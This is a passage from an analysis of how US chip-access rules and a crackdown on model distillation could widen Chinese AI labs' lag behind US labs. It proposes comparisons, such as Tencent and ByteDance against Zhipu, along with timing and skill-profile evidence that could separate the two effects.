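| Compute | Grow, mostly after existing data centres' grace period ends in February | Those that rented the most abroad |
| Capital | Change little for labs that have raised enough | Startups |
| Training data | Shrink as annotation improves | Those that were late to invest in it |
| Talent spread over many labs | Change little until labs merge or close | Small labs |
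| A late start | Shrink slowly | The newest labs |
| Dependence on distillation | Grow, starting before February | Those that distilled the most |

The rule's effect is best tested by comparing labs that it affects differently. A growing lag wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because US labs could also speed up for unrelated reasons. If a heavily exposed lab's lag rose from five months to nine while a less exposed lab's rose from seven to eight, the rule would be a plausible cause of three of the first lab's four extra months. The other month would be due to something that affected both labs.

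The distillation crackdown makes this comparison hard to interpret, because US labs tightened their safeguards in the same few months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers now face both problems at once. The two effects are hardest to separate for Moonshot, which rented chips abroad and which both Anthropic and OpenAI accuse of distillation. If Kimi K4 is late or weak, the reason could be lost access to chips or to distillation.

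Tencent and ByteDance would be a better test of whether compute or distillation matters more. Tencent leases large numbers of chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia and ByteDance also uses data centres abroad, but neither is among the seven labs that Anthropic accused of distillation or the six companies that US security agencies named in a September advisory. If these two fall behind while the accused labs with less exposure to the rule do not, lost compute is the likelier cause. Zhipu is closer to the opposite case, because Anthropic accuses it of distillation but it has partly moved to its own data centre. If Zhipu's models fall behind while Tencent's keep pace, distillation probably mattered more.

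Neither comparison would be conclusive. Tencent and ByteDance may have distilled without anyone noticing. Zhipu may still rent some chips abroad, and its GLM-5.5 had missed its planned date before the rule could have had much effect. Tencent also plans a much bigger next model, which could take longer for that reason alone.

The way a lab falls behind may help show whether it lacks compute or can no longer distill a stronger model. A lab that has lost compute would probably train a smaller model, use fewer tokens or take longer over the run. Without distillation, a lab could still complete a large run, but it would probably fall behind mainly in skills such as coding and tool use, which the distillation campaigns targeted most. Timing also helps, because the safeguards were in place by October. A lag that starts growing in early 2027 would therefore point more to distillation than one that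 starts growing in the summer.

Even with good data, it may be impossible to say how much of a delay comes from losing distillation and how much from losing compute, because each loss adds to the delay caused by the other. Suppose losing distillation means a lab needs 25% more compute for its next model, and the rule cuts its compute supply by 30%. The first loss alone would make the work take 25% longer, and the second alone would make it take 43% longer. Together they would make it take 79% longer, which is more than the 68% you get by adding the two.

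Beijing could also weaken the test by letting in the H200s it has been holding back. Chinese labs would then regain some of the compute they had lost, so a steady lag in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether they had needed it.
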